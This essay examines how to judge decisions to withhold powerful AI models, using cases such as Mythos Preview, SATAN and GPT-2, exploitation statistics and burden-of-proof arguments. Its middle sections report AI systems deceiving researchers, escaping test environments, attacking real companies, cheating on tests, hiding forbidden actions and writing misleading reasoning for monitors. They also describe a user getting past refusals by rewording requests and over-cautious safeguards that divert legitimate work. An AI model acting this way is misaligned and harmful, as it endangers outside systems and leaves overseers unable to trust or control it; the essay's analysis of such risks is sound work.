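If defenders have already used the model to repair most of the flaws it can find, so that only 8% of attackers succeed even with its help, there will be 8 successful attacks, fewer than if the model had never existed. The model's skill is the same as in the previous case. The number of attackers is also a guess. If only one person in a million would try, release to an unprepared world would mean 4 successful attacks instead of 40.

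A good test can help estimate one of these numbers, the rise from 10% to 40%, if the test systems resemble real ones. Project Glasswing could help estimate how quickly large organizations make repairs. No laboratory test can show how many people would attempt an attack. Counting the partners' attacks on others wouldn't help either, because Anthropic chose the partners for being trustworthy.

Anthropic came closer to measuring what people would do with the model by asking volunteers with doctorates to plan a biological catastrophe with its help. Experts judged that every plan had critical faults, although specialists could regularly produce largely workable plans. This kind of exercise, called an uplift trial, is more informative than a quiz because it includes the person who would have to use the answers. But the volunteers were not trying to hurt anyone, and a malicious group might persist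 for years.

Withholding Mythos Preview also cut off one of the usual sources of evidence about misuse. Anthropic normally learns from the accounts it catches doing harm and from outsiders it pays to find ways around its safeguards. It acknowledged that for this model it would have to run both programmes on models that were already generally available. It monitored what partners did with Mythos Preview but did not block suspicious requests, since defenders need to do many things that would look alarming if a stranger did them. So the company could not see how well blocking would hold up against determined criminals using this model. According to Axios, it planned to try new safeguards first on its less powerful Opus models, which is a sensible but less demanding test.

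How defenders would react is also uncertain. Epoch AI thought that if abilities like these became widely available, organizations would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. They might do so, since people often become more careful once a danger is obvious, but a small business with no technical staff might be unable to. A withheld model warns defenders without putting them under the pressure of actual attacks, so their response to it is a poor guide to how they would behave under that pressure.

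Testing one copy of a model at a time can also miss what happens when many copies interact. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. His research found that a group of AI agents can behave differently depending on its size.

### Benefits outside the laboratory

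Anthropic let its partners use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, although it was also much better than earlier models at research, programming and office work. Only Anthropic and a few testers could find out how useful it was to a chemist or a translator.

Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview for their own work from 24 February onward. In the early weeks, some of them credited the model with major research contributions. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller or different from what people had thought. Sometimes the model had only carried out a person's plan. Outside testers got more encouraging results when they gave it a machine-learning problem whose solution had never been published. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need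 several days to a week to match Mythos Preview on a simpler version of the task. They also noticed that it was overconfident and did too little to test its ideas.

Other withheld models have produced publicly visible benefits. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results.

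Still, these achievements reflect the interests of people who work at AI companies. Hayek's argument applies here because the most valuable use of a model may depend on something that only a farm vet or a tax clerk knows, and neither of them can try the model. Companies are also more likely to announce a famous proof than a month of useless answers, so the published successes are a biased sample.

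Excluded users still had Opus 4.6 and its competitors, so they lost only the withheld model's advantage over those models, and only until something similar became available. Some people will have lost nothing and others a great deal, and the tests do not show how many people were in each group.

### Who controls the evidence

Anthropic could not publish most of its findings without helping attackers, because maintainers had fixed so few of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They partly addressed this by publishing hashes of several secret documents. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing the document changes the code. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. The company promised to publish each document within 135 days of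 reporting the relevant flaw to the software's maintainers.

This prevents Anthropic from inventing a discovery afterwards, but it does not show how many searches failed, and the company can still choose its most impressive discoveries.

The claim that there were thousands more serious flaws depended on a sample of 198 of the model's reports, which professional reviewers checked by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. That agreement is impressive, but whether it applies to the remaining thousands depends on how Anthropic picked the 198.

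A company that withholds a model has a reason to exaggerate its danger, because a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity for the next one. It also has a reason to play down anything that might bring lawsuits or stricter laws. Statements against the company's interest are therefore the easiest to believe. The system card contains several. In it, Anthropic admits that it found oversights late in its own testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. It also concludes that its judgments increasingly rested on opinion, because the model had become too capable for many of the objective tests.

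Two similar decisions in late September came with much less information. On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and the company needed to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that in internal tests the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive researchers, and had done things outside its assigned tasks. News reports disagreed on whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model.

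Two days later Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google gave only restricted access to the model.

Anthropic was mainly worried about what people would do with Mythos Preview, so it made sense to give the model to people it trusted. OpenAI, by contrast, was worried about actions its model might take that nobody had asked for. Choosing trustworthy users helps much less with that problem, because even a careful user can give an ordinary instruction and get an unauthorized action.

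Baronchelli thought OpenAI was right to hold back a model that had failed its safety standard, and compared it to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. An engineer could inspect a car's brakes, but outsiders knew only that the model had missed a standard, not how far it had fallen short or how often it misbehaved. They therefore could not judge whether the decision was justified at the time.

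After an earlier incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to do. An older model without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Weeks after this reassuring result, OpenAI was worried about the same kind of behaviour in the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Either the improvement had not carried over or the test was too narrow to reveal the problem, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned in the same Science Media Centre collection that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared might not remove the fault's cause. He welcomed OpenAI's decision but did not want such choices to depend only on a company's voluntary process.

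### Incidents during testing

Testing a model that is withheld from the public can still cause harm outside the company, much as experiments on a dangerous virus can cause harm outside the lab. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days later, and by September it had found a fourth incident.

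All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside firm. The instructions gave Claude a fictional target to break into and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's September assessment describes what followed. A model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, recognizing that the company was real but assuming that the exercise allowed the attack. A research model that Anthropic had never released broke into other organizations' accounts, then stopped when it realized that they were real. When researchers re-ran that moment, however, the model usually continued the attack,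 so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty set-up, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real but interpreted it in whatever way let the task continue. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the situation was real, the model mentioned possible harm more readily but usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic admitted that it had been too confident in inferring the models' beliefs from what they wrote. If the company had stopped at its first report, people outside it would have had a milder account than the evidence supported.

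Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of behaviour as serious as that seen in these events, perhaps partly because such behaviour is rare. The first search covered about 141,000 test records in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. If such runs occur at random at that rate, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 4% chance of including one. A later search started from 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, although most of those records came from other kinds of work.

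But more of the same tests might not have helped. Anthropic had never given its models an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its testers had not thought of that situation and came across it only because somebody set up an exercise wrongly. Anthropic has now added such an exercise, which will catch this fault if it returns but will probably not catch other faults that nobody has anticipated.

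Researchers then tried to reproduce the behaviour safely in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show whether they would have held back if real people had been at risk.

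A more realistic test would answer the question better, but it would also expose outsiders to harm. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there. In all these tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds for customers because the testers wanted to see the models' full abilities. Testers and anyone else within the model's reach may therefore be the people most exposed to an unsafe model.

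Mythos Preview had already caused smaller alarms inside Anthropic. Testers asked an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. It did both and, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they apparently recognized as forbidden and tried to hide it. Anthropic considered the finished model its best-behaved yet, but also the most likely to do serious harm through misbehaviour. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

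### Models that may never be released

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that withholding models is temporary. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the companies, and reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous and too few to establish how common these views were among thousands of employees, but they had seen evidence that the public had not.

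Mills's sources were mainly concerned that the models had become hard to control and observe. Developers have long relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for whoever was monitoring them. If so, testing becomes less informative as models improve, and more months of the same tests may not settle whether a model is safe. Researchers would then learn from waiting only if they invented better methods in the meantime.

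Keeping a model inside the company also doesn't remove all of the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began during training. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, had made a similar point in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Somebody inside the company might misuse an unreleased model, or it might leak to an adversary. After its July incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security, and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

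Stopping training would reduce these dangers further, but it would restrict research and remove the model that people wanted to study. Internal use keeps the model available for study, but the company that controls the results also profits from using the model. A company that plans to release a model in six months has a reason to find out whether its fears are correct, because customers and critics will soon have access to the model. Without a planned release, the company lacks that reason, and outsiders may have to wait until another company offers something similar.

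## What happened when withheld AI capabilities became available

Withheld AI capabilities have usually become available to outsiders fairly soon, either because another developer built something similar or because the first one released its model with new safeguards. People can then judge the restriction by comparing what happens with what they had feared.

The delay may have changed the result, though. If a model comes out in November and nothing terrible happens, people learn what release does after seven months of warnings and repairs, but not whether an April release would have caused the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. The absence of visible harm has three possible explanations: people overstated the danger, the delay gave defenders time to prepare, or the harm is slow to appear or hard to see. Anyone who assumes the first without ruling out the second may be mistaking successful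 preparation for a lack of danger, an error known as the preparedness paradox.

### SATAN

In April 1995 the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a free program that checked the computers on a network for known security weaknesses. They hoped administrators would use it to repair their own networks, but intruders could just as easily use it to find weaknesses in other people's. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), an essay sponsored by a free-speech organization, collects predictions that the release would be disastrous. Donn Parker, a veteran computer security expert, wanted the program's distribution controlled and thought the internet was on the verge of "information anarchy". Farmer himself expected the program to do serious damage to some people.

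Nobody restricted SATAN, so this case tests the forecast behind a proposed restriction. People downloaded the program more than 10,000 times within a few weeks. Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, joked to a security mailing list that its members had survived. Klaus, who had written a rival scanner called ISS, doubted that many intruders would bother with a program that needed 32 megabytes of memory, then a large amount. After a month, Parker admitted that his predictions had not come true but suggested they still would.

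Two days or a month is too short to prove much. Better evidence comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of intrusions. *CERT Coordination Center Statistics* lists 2,341 incidents in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, an increase of 3%, compared with 75% the year before. Growth slowed partly because other response teams had begun to take some of the reports and CERT/CC's staff had become better at recognizing when several reports were part of one large incident.

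CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:01*, published in late July 1995, described sharp increases in two kinds of attack, reported that many of the attacks had succeeded, and warned that programs to automate one kind had become widespread. Howard's *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995* (1997) studied 4,299 incidents from CERT/CC's records and found a spike in successful break-ins in June 1995, two months after SATAN came out.

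SATAN may not explain the spike, because there was another large one in February 1994, before anyone could download it. Only 111 of Howard's incident records (2.6%) mention a scanner of any kind, though the true number was probably higher, because CERT/CC's staff did not record intruders' methods consistently. Intruders could also use ISS, which had been available since 1993. In November, CERT/CC's *CERT Summary CS-95:03* (1995) named ISS as the scanner intruders were using.

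Preparation does not explain why the disaster never happened. In late 1996 Farmer used SATAN and a few other simple checks to survey about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks, newspapers and federal agencies, along with 500 other systems for comparison. Farmer (1996) reported in *Shall We Dust Moscow?* that nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites had serious potential weaknesses, about twice the rate in the comparison group. Garfinkel (1996) wrote in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* that 31% were highly vulnerable and another 34% somewhat vulnerable. Anyone could have used SATAN to find these weaknesses during the previous 20 months, yet most of the sites had evidently not fixed them.

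Neglect did cause some harm. Intruders defaced the websites of the US Department of Justice and the CIA in August and September 1996. CERT/CC counted 9,859 incidents in 1999. From 2004 it stopped publishing the figure, explaining that automated tools had made attacks so common that the count was no longer informative. Parker was wrong about 1995 but right that automated attacks would grow. Nobody can say how much SATAN contributed to that growth.

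The parallel with Mythos Preview is limited. Maier (2026) points out in *Before Mythos There Was SATAN* that SATAN worked through a list of known weaknesses, whereas Mythos finds unknown ones and writes programs to exploit them. An administrator in 1995 could fix everything SATAN looked for before an intruder ran it, but nobody can fix a flaw that only the attacker has found. The SATAN story is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of imminent disaster, even from experts, but it is weak evidence about a much more capable tool.

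### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI described four versions of its language model GPT-2 but released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or fill social media with abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Releasing a model in steps and observing what happens between them is called a staged release. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers had few historical examples of how to handle risky work, so OpenAI was generating its own evidence.

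In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate campaigns. They saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people who knew little about machine learning, and this discussion had declined by May. They found nobody writing code for spam or fraud.

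This method would miss the most capable attackers, because governments and organized criminals do not usually plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

Even a perfect search for misuse could not have shown what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. Until November, the public had only the smaller versions, so the absence of misuse was mainly evidence about those versions. By then, the full model was also much less unusual. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model. Other developers released larger models between August and November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, partly so that others could study a complete example of a staged release.

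The most useful evidence came from comparing successive versions of the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a 10-point scale. The average was 6.07 for the version released in May, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. Because the full model scored only 0.19 higher than the August version, releasing it in August would probably have made little difference. The scores are less helpful for judging the restriction in February, when the public had only the smallest version, and they don't measure whether the text could be used to commit fraud successfully.

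Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes this view and suggests that the feared harms failed to appear partly because alternatives already existed. Alternatives can explain why OpenAI's release changed little, but they cannot explain why misuse was rare, because they made misuse easier. A likelier reason is that GPT-2 was not very useful for it. Solaiman and colleagues found that people still had to supervise the model closely to get consistently convincing messages. OpenAI probably overstated the danger of GPT-2, at least from unskilled users.

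### GPT-5.5 and Fable 5

The argument began again within weeks after Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. If the two models were equally capable, this would be good evidence that Anthropic had been too cautious.

Epoch AI replied in June that the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview was misleading. Some testers had used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview. On other tests both models scored close to the maximum, which hid any difference between them. On Epoch's index, which includes newer and harder tests, GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. The margins of error overlap, so the true gap could be small.

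GPT-5.5's launch is therefore evidence about a probably weaker model, which people had observed only briefly when this argument began. OpenAI also reserved unrestricted use of its models' hacking abilities for vetted researchers and partners, so the launch did not show what would happen if everyone had that access.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's successor, which Anthropic gave only to selected users. The two differ in their safeguards. When someone makes a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that is less able to help.

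This ended the restriction for a tax clerk but not for someone trying to break into computer systems. The clerk can now find out what a model of this class does for her work, which nobody outside a small group could do in April. If little harm follows, that would not show that Anthropic could safely have released Mythos Preview without safeguards, because the safeguards could be working or few people could be trying to do harm. Records of how often people get around the safeguards, and what they do afterwards, would help distinguish these explanations.

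The safeguards also create one-sided feedback. Anthropic deliberately made them over-cautious at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work goes to the weaker model, Opus 4.8. A biologist who gets a poor answer from Opus 4.8 cannot see the answer Fable 5 would have given her.

### How far behind open-weight models are

People who download an open-weight model can remove safeguards like these, so an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would be a much better test of Anthropic's original fear.

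Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Lawfare, 26 June) that open-weight models had "closed the gap" enough to be extremely useful for many hacking tasks. His main evidence was a test of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released in January. The model was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the abilities that had worried Anthropic. Both comparison models were also older than Mythos Preview.

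Less than a month later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave a more precise estimate, citing two testing organizations that placed GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had come out four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models did not yet have the abilities of Mythos Preview.

So the title of Uren's article went further than his evidence, which better supports his narrower point that routine hacking no longer needs a frontier model. He described a young man in Ethiopia, apparently with little skill, who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their rules, and he got around those by rewording his requests and insisting that he had permission. Uren thought that by June a free model running on the man's own computer could have done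 the same. If he is right, withholding the best model does little to prevent such crimes. It may still prevent attacks that depend on discovering new flaws.

If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Epoch doubted that anyone could predict the date this way, because Mythos was so far ahead of the earlier trend.

In October the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. It published the weights in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

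Removing attack material may only partly weaken a model's hacking ability, because much of that ability comes from being good at programming. People who have the weights can also train the model on attack material themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be less capable than Mythos Preview, but its release was closer to what Anthropic feared than the launch of GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 was, because Moonshot cannot take the weights back. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for only a month.

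### Attacks on real systems in 2026

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of software flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the list grew by 495 in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of newly published flaws rose by 45%. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that the exploited flaws equalled 1.4% of the published ones, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The figure was still about 1.4% in mid-November, when the year's total of published flaws passed 100,000 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

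Attackers were no more likely to target flaws discovered with AI than other flaws. Garrity found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%. He concluded that the threat from AI was real but modest, and that people had overhyped it.

A steady percentage can still hide a growing number of attacks. Researchers published about 48,000 flaws in 2025, and 1.9% of that is roughly 900. At 1.4%, the 100,000 flaws published by mid-November 2026 would mean about 1,400 exploited ones, an increase of more than half with six weeks of the year left. This is a rough calculation, but other counts also rose:

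- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a shorter list of exploited flaws. In October, researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, found that additions to it had risen 37% in a year while published flaws had risen 105%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.
- KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the same list by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025.
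- Google found that exploitations had grown by almost 100%, as reported by Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

The counts differ partly because they use different rules and cover different periods. The number of published flaws also depends on reporting habits. For example, Linux developers began in 2024 to record thousands of routine bug fixes as security flaws (Epoch AI, 2026). This lowers the percentage of published flaws that attackers exploit, even if attackers behave as before.

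None of these lists counts victims, so a flaw that criminals used once adds as much to the total as one they used against 10,000 companies. The lists also don't show whether the attackers used AI, let alone whether they would have attacked more often with Mythos Preview.

### Three explanations of the quiet

There has been no catastrophe so far, and some evidence suggests that people overstated the danger. In the first half of 2026, attackers targeted about 200 security flaws within 31 days of publication, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025, although researchers were publishing far more flaws. In October Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories, compared with about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited only one of the flaws described. Criminals may already have had more flaws than they could use, in which case a model that finds new ones would not help them much.

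The ability was real. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to Epoch, they used at least three previously unknown flaws. Any exaggeration was probably about how many people would use such an ability for crime and how soon.

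The delay may also have helped. Epoch thought the restrictions were probably why the most capable models had so far mainly benefited cybersecurity, and pointed to the many serious flaws that companies were disclosing and repairing. Garrity's figures show a smaller effect. Anthropic said its programme had produced 23,019 findings, but by mid-year only 126 had led to published flaws. Cornelißen puts the number at 442 by 9 November, about 0.5% of all the flaws published in 2026.

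Those figures may be too low, because a partner such as Microsoft can repair its own software without crediting Anthropic. The surge in Microsoft's advisories is consistent with defenders using their head start, though Microsoft also had other AI tools. But a repair protects only those who install it, and attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

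That interval is also why the harm may simply be late. Suppose that attackers eventually exploit 2% of all flaws, always half a year after publication, and that researchers publish 30,000 flaws in one half-year and 43,500 in the next, an increase of 45%. In the second half-year, attackers exploit 2% of the earlier 30,000, which is 600. Compared with the 43,500 flaws published in the same period, that is

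600 ÷ 43,500 = 1.4%

The percentage has fallen from 2% to 1.4%, although the new flaws are as dangerous as the old ones. If the number of flaws published stays at 43,500, the percentage returns to 2% in the next half-year. Garrity warned that evidence of attacks often takes months or years to surface, so it was too early to tell whether exploitation would catch up.

Lateness cannot explain why the number of very early attacks stayed flat, but Garrity's detailed figures stop in June, just as Microsoft's advisories began to surge. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both exploitation and discovery. Some harm will also stay hidden, because spies who use a new flaw to enter a network try to avoid detection.

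### Those who did not prepare

All three explanations fit a quiet first few months, but they predict different things about organizations that ignored the warnings.

| Explanation | Organizations that did not prepare | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **People overstated the danger** | They suffer no more than those that prepared | The quiet continues |
| **The delay let defenders prepare** | They suffer more than those that prepared | Harm stays concentrated among the unprepared |
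| **Harm is late or unseen** | They seem to suffer no more at first | Investigators discover attacks that began earlier, or new attacks increase |

Troy Hunt, who runs the data-breach website Have I Been Pwned, used this kind of evidence in October 2026 when writing about a software flaw rather than a withheld model. Some people had expected the flaw, PHP2Shell, to cause chaos across the internet. In *Weekly Update 527*, Hunt (2026) wrote that it had taken days to find a single reliable report of a breach caused by it. He did not think precautions explained this, because none had been taken on a huge number of neglected websites. Attackers could have broken into those sites if the flaw had been easy to use.

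Hunt's reasoning is the same as Quiggin's about Italy and Y2K, and it has similar weaknesses. Hosting companies can block attacks for customers who do nothing, much as Italy benefited from repairs made elsewhere. The owner of an abandoned website may not notice a break-in, and Hunt was writing only about a week after the alarm. His argument is strong evidence against an immediate disaster, but weaker evidence that the flaw was harmless.

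Researchers could apply this reasoning to AI models by comparing companies of similar size that run the same software but install patches at different speeds. This would be fairer than comparing organizations that received Mythos Preview with those that did not. That comparison would not be a natural experiment, because Anthropic chose partners that maintain important software, and attackers may also prefer important targets. The study could usefully include small websites, because a third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems.

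Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that people overstated the danger, that preparation prevented the harm, or that the harm is late. Three months after a powerful open-weight model comes out, unprepared organizations have suffered no more than prepared ones. She thinks this result had a 90% chance under the first explanation, 20% under the second and 80% under the third. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities become 47%, 11% and 42%. She can now largely dismiss preparation as the explanation, but she still cannot tell whether the danger was exaggerated or the harm is delayed.

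After a year with no change, she might put the chance of that result at only 30% if the harm is late, which would make the probabilities 64%, 14% and 21%. The extra time helps separate the two explanations that the first three months could not, provided somebody is looking for hidden attacks.

### Predictions recorded in advance

A prediction is most useful here if people write it down before the release and say what would count against it. In July 2026 forecasters expected roughly 66,000 published flaws for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The total passed 100,000 in November, so the forecast was clearly much too low. But it was about the number of flaws found, which is a poor guide to harm.

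In July, Epoch predicted that if abilities like those of Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol became widely available, there would be many more attacks at least as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face. If Kimi K3.1 Pro or its successors reach that level and no such attacks follow, the prediction will look wrong. A large increase in such attacks would support it but wouldn't show whether the months of restricted access had reduced the damage.

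Axios reported on 9 October that AI companies expected a major AI catastrophe within six to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. Lawson (2026), who discusses the report in *The Day After 2*, was sceptical because officials and companies had been rehearsing similar disasters for thirty years, and the AI companies were using their forecast to press Congress to act.

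That record is a reason to start with a low estimate, but it comes from a period when attackers had much weaker tools. The companies' forecast has a deadline, October 2027. Parker gave none in 1995, so he could still predict the disaster after a month passed without one. The companies' forecast would be easier to check if they had also said how many people would have to lose power or access to their money, and for how long, before the attack counted as a catastrophe.

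## Burdens of proof and restrictions designed to be tested

Congress could wait until October 2027 to see whether the AI companies' forecast of a catastrophe comes true, but by then it might be too late to prevent one. If Congress restricts AI sooner and nothing terrible happens, people will disagree about whether the restriction was necessary, as they still do about the Y2K repairs. Legislators therefore have to decide how much evidence to require and which side must provide it. When a restriction keeps evidence from emerging, that decision often determines the outcome, because the side that has to prove its case usually can't.

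### What a standard of proof assumes

Suppose that restricting a safe activity would cost society R, and that permitting a dangerous one would cost it D. If p is the probability that the activity is dangerous, a restriction has the lower expected cost when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × R, which means when

p > R ÷ (R + D)

A legislator who will not restrict anything until she is 95% sure it is dangerous acts as though a mistaken restriction were 19 times as harmful as a mistaken permission. One who will not permit anything until she is 95% sure it is safe assumes the reverse. Either ratio could be right for some activities, but neither can be right for all.

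The threshold also depends on the rule. If banning a safe technology would do as much harm as permitting a dangerous one, a ban is justified only when the probability of danger is above 50%. A rule that only requires companies to report accidents does much less harm. If it did 1 unit of harm and would prevent 99 units of harm from a dangerous technology, a probability just above 1% would justify it.

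The formula treats p as fixed, but the decision also affects how much people will know about p in a year's time.

### Rules that produce evidence

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, saying that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get.

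They think the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also learn most about what is easy to measure, such as whether a model insults a group of people, and less about subtler prejudice in its answers. Many researchers have taken money or jobs from the companies that regulation would affect. A technology can also have a good record right up to a disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did when it flew successfully nine times before exploding in 1986.

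Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. A process rule limits how they do it, much like a requirement to print nutrition facts on food labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance about AI's risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules would reduce the ignorance.

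They list 15 goals for such rules. Governments could require developers to register their most powerful models, let outsiders assess the risks, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

Companies may not keep good records unless the law makes them. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a possible defect could later help someone sue the company, so an engineer who notices a danger has a reason not to write it down. Casper and colleagues therefore want documentation to be compulsory and courts to be able to compare a company's records with its competitors'.

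Their list's main weakness is that it would mostly produce evidence about danger. Reports on how people use a released model would show some of its benefits, but nobody can write such a report about a model the public has never used. A legislature that relied on the list alone could learn a lot about AI's risks but very little about the benefits lost to its own restrictions.

### Restricting without demonstrated harm

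Casper and colleagues criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, but it also calls for incident reporting and monitoring. It requires a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. Much of the dispute is therefore about which rules commit a society to something hard to undo.

Such rules warrant caution. If legislators restrict an activity without evidence that it does harm, a continued lack of evidence gives them no reason to lift the restriction, because the same lack did not stop them from imposing it. Critics would have to prove that the activity is safe, and the restriction would prevent them from doing so. Joshi makes a similar point about speech, requiring a censor to have more evidence than she would need to believe that a claim is false.

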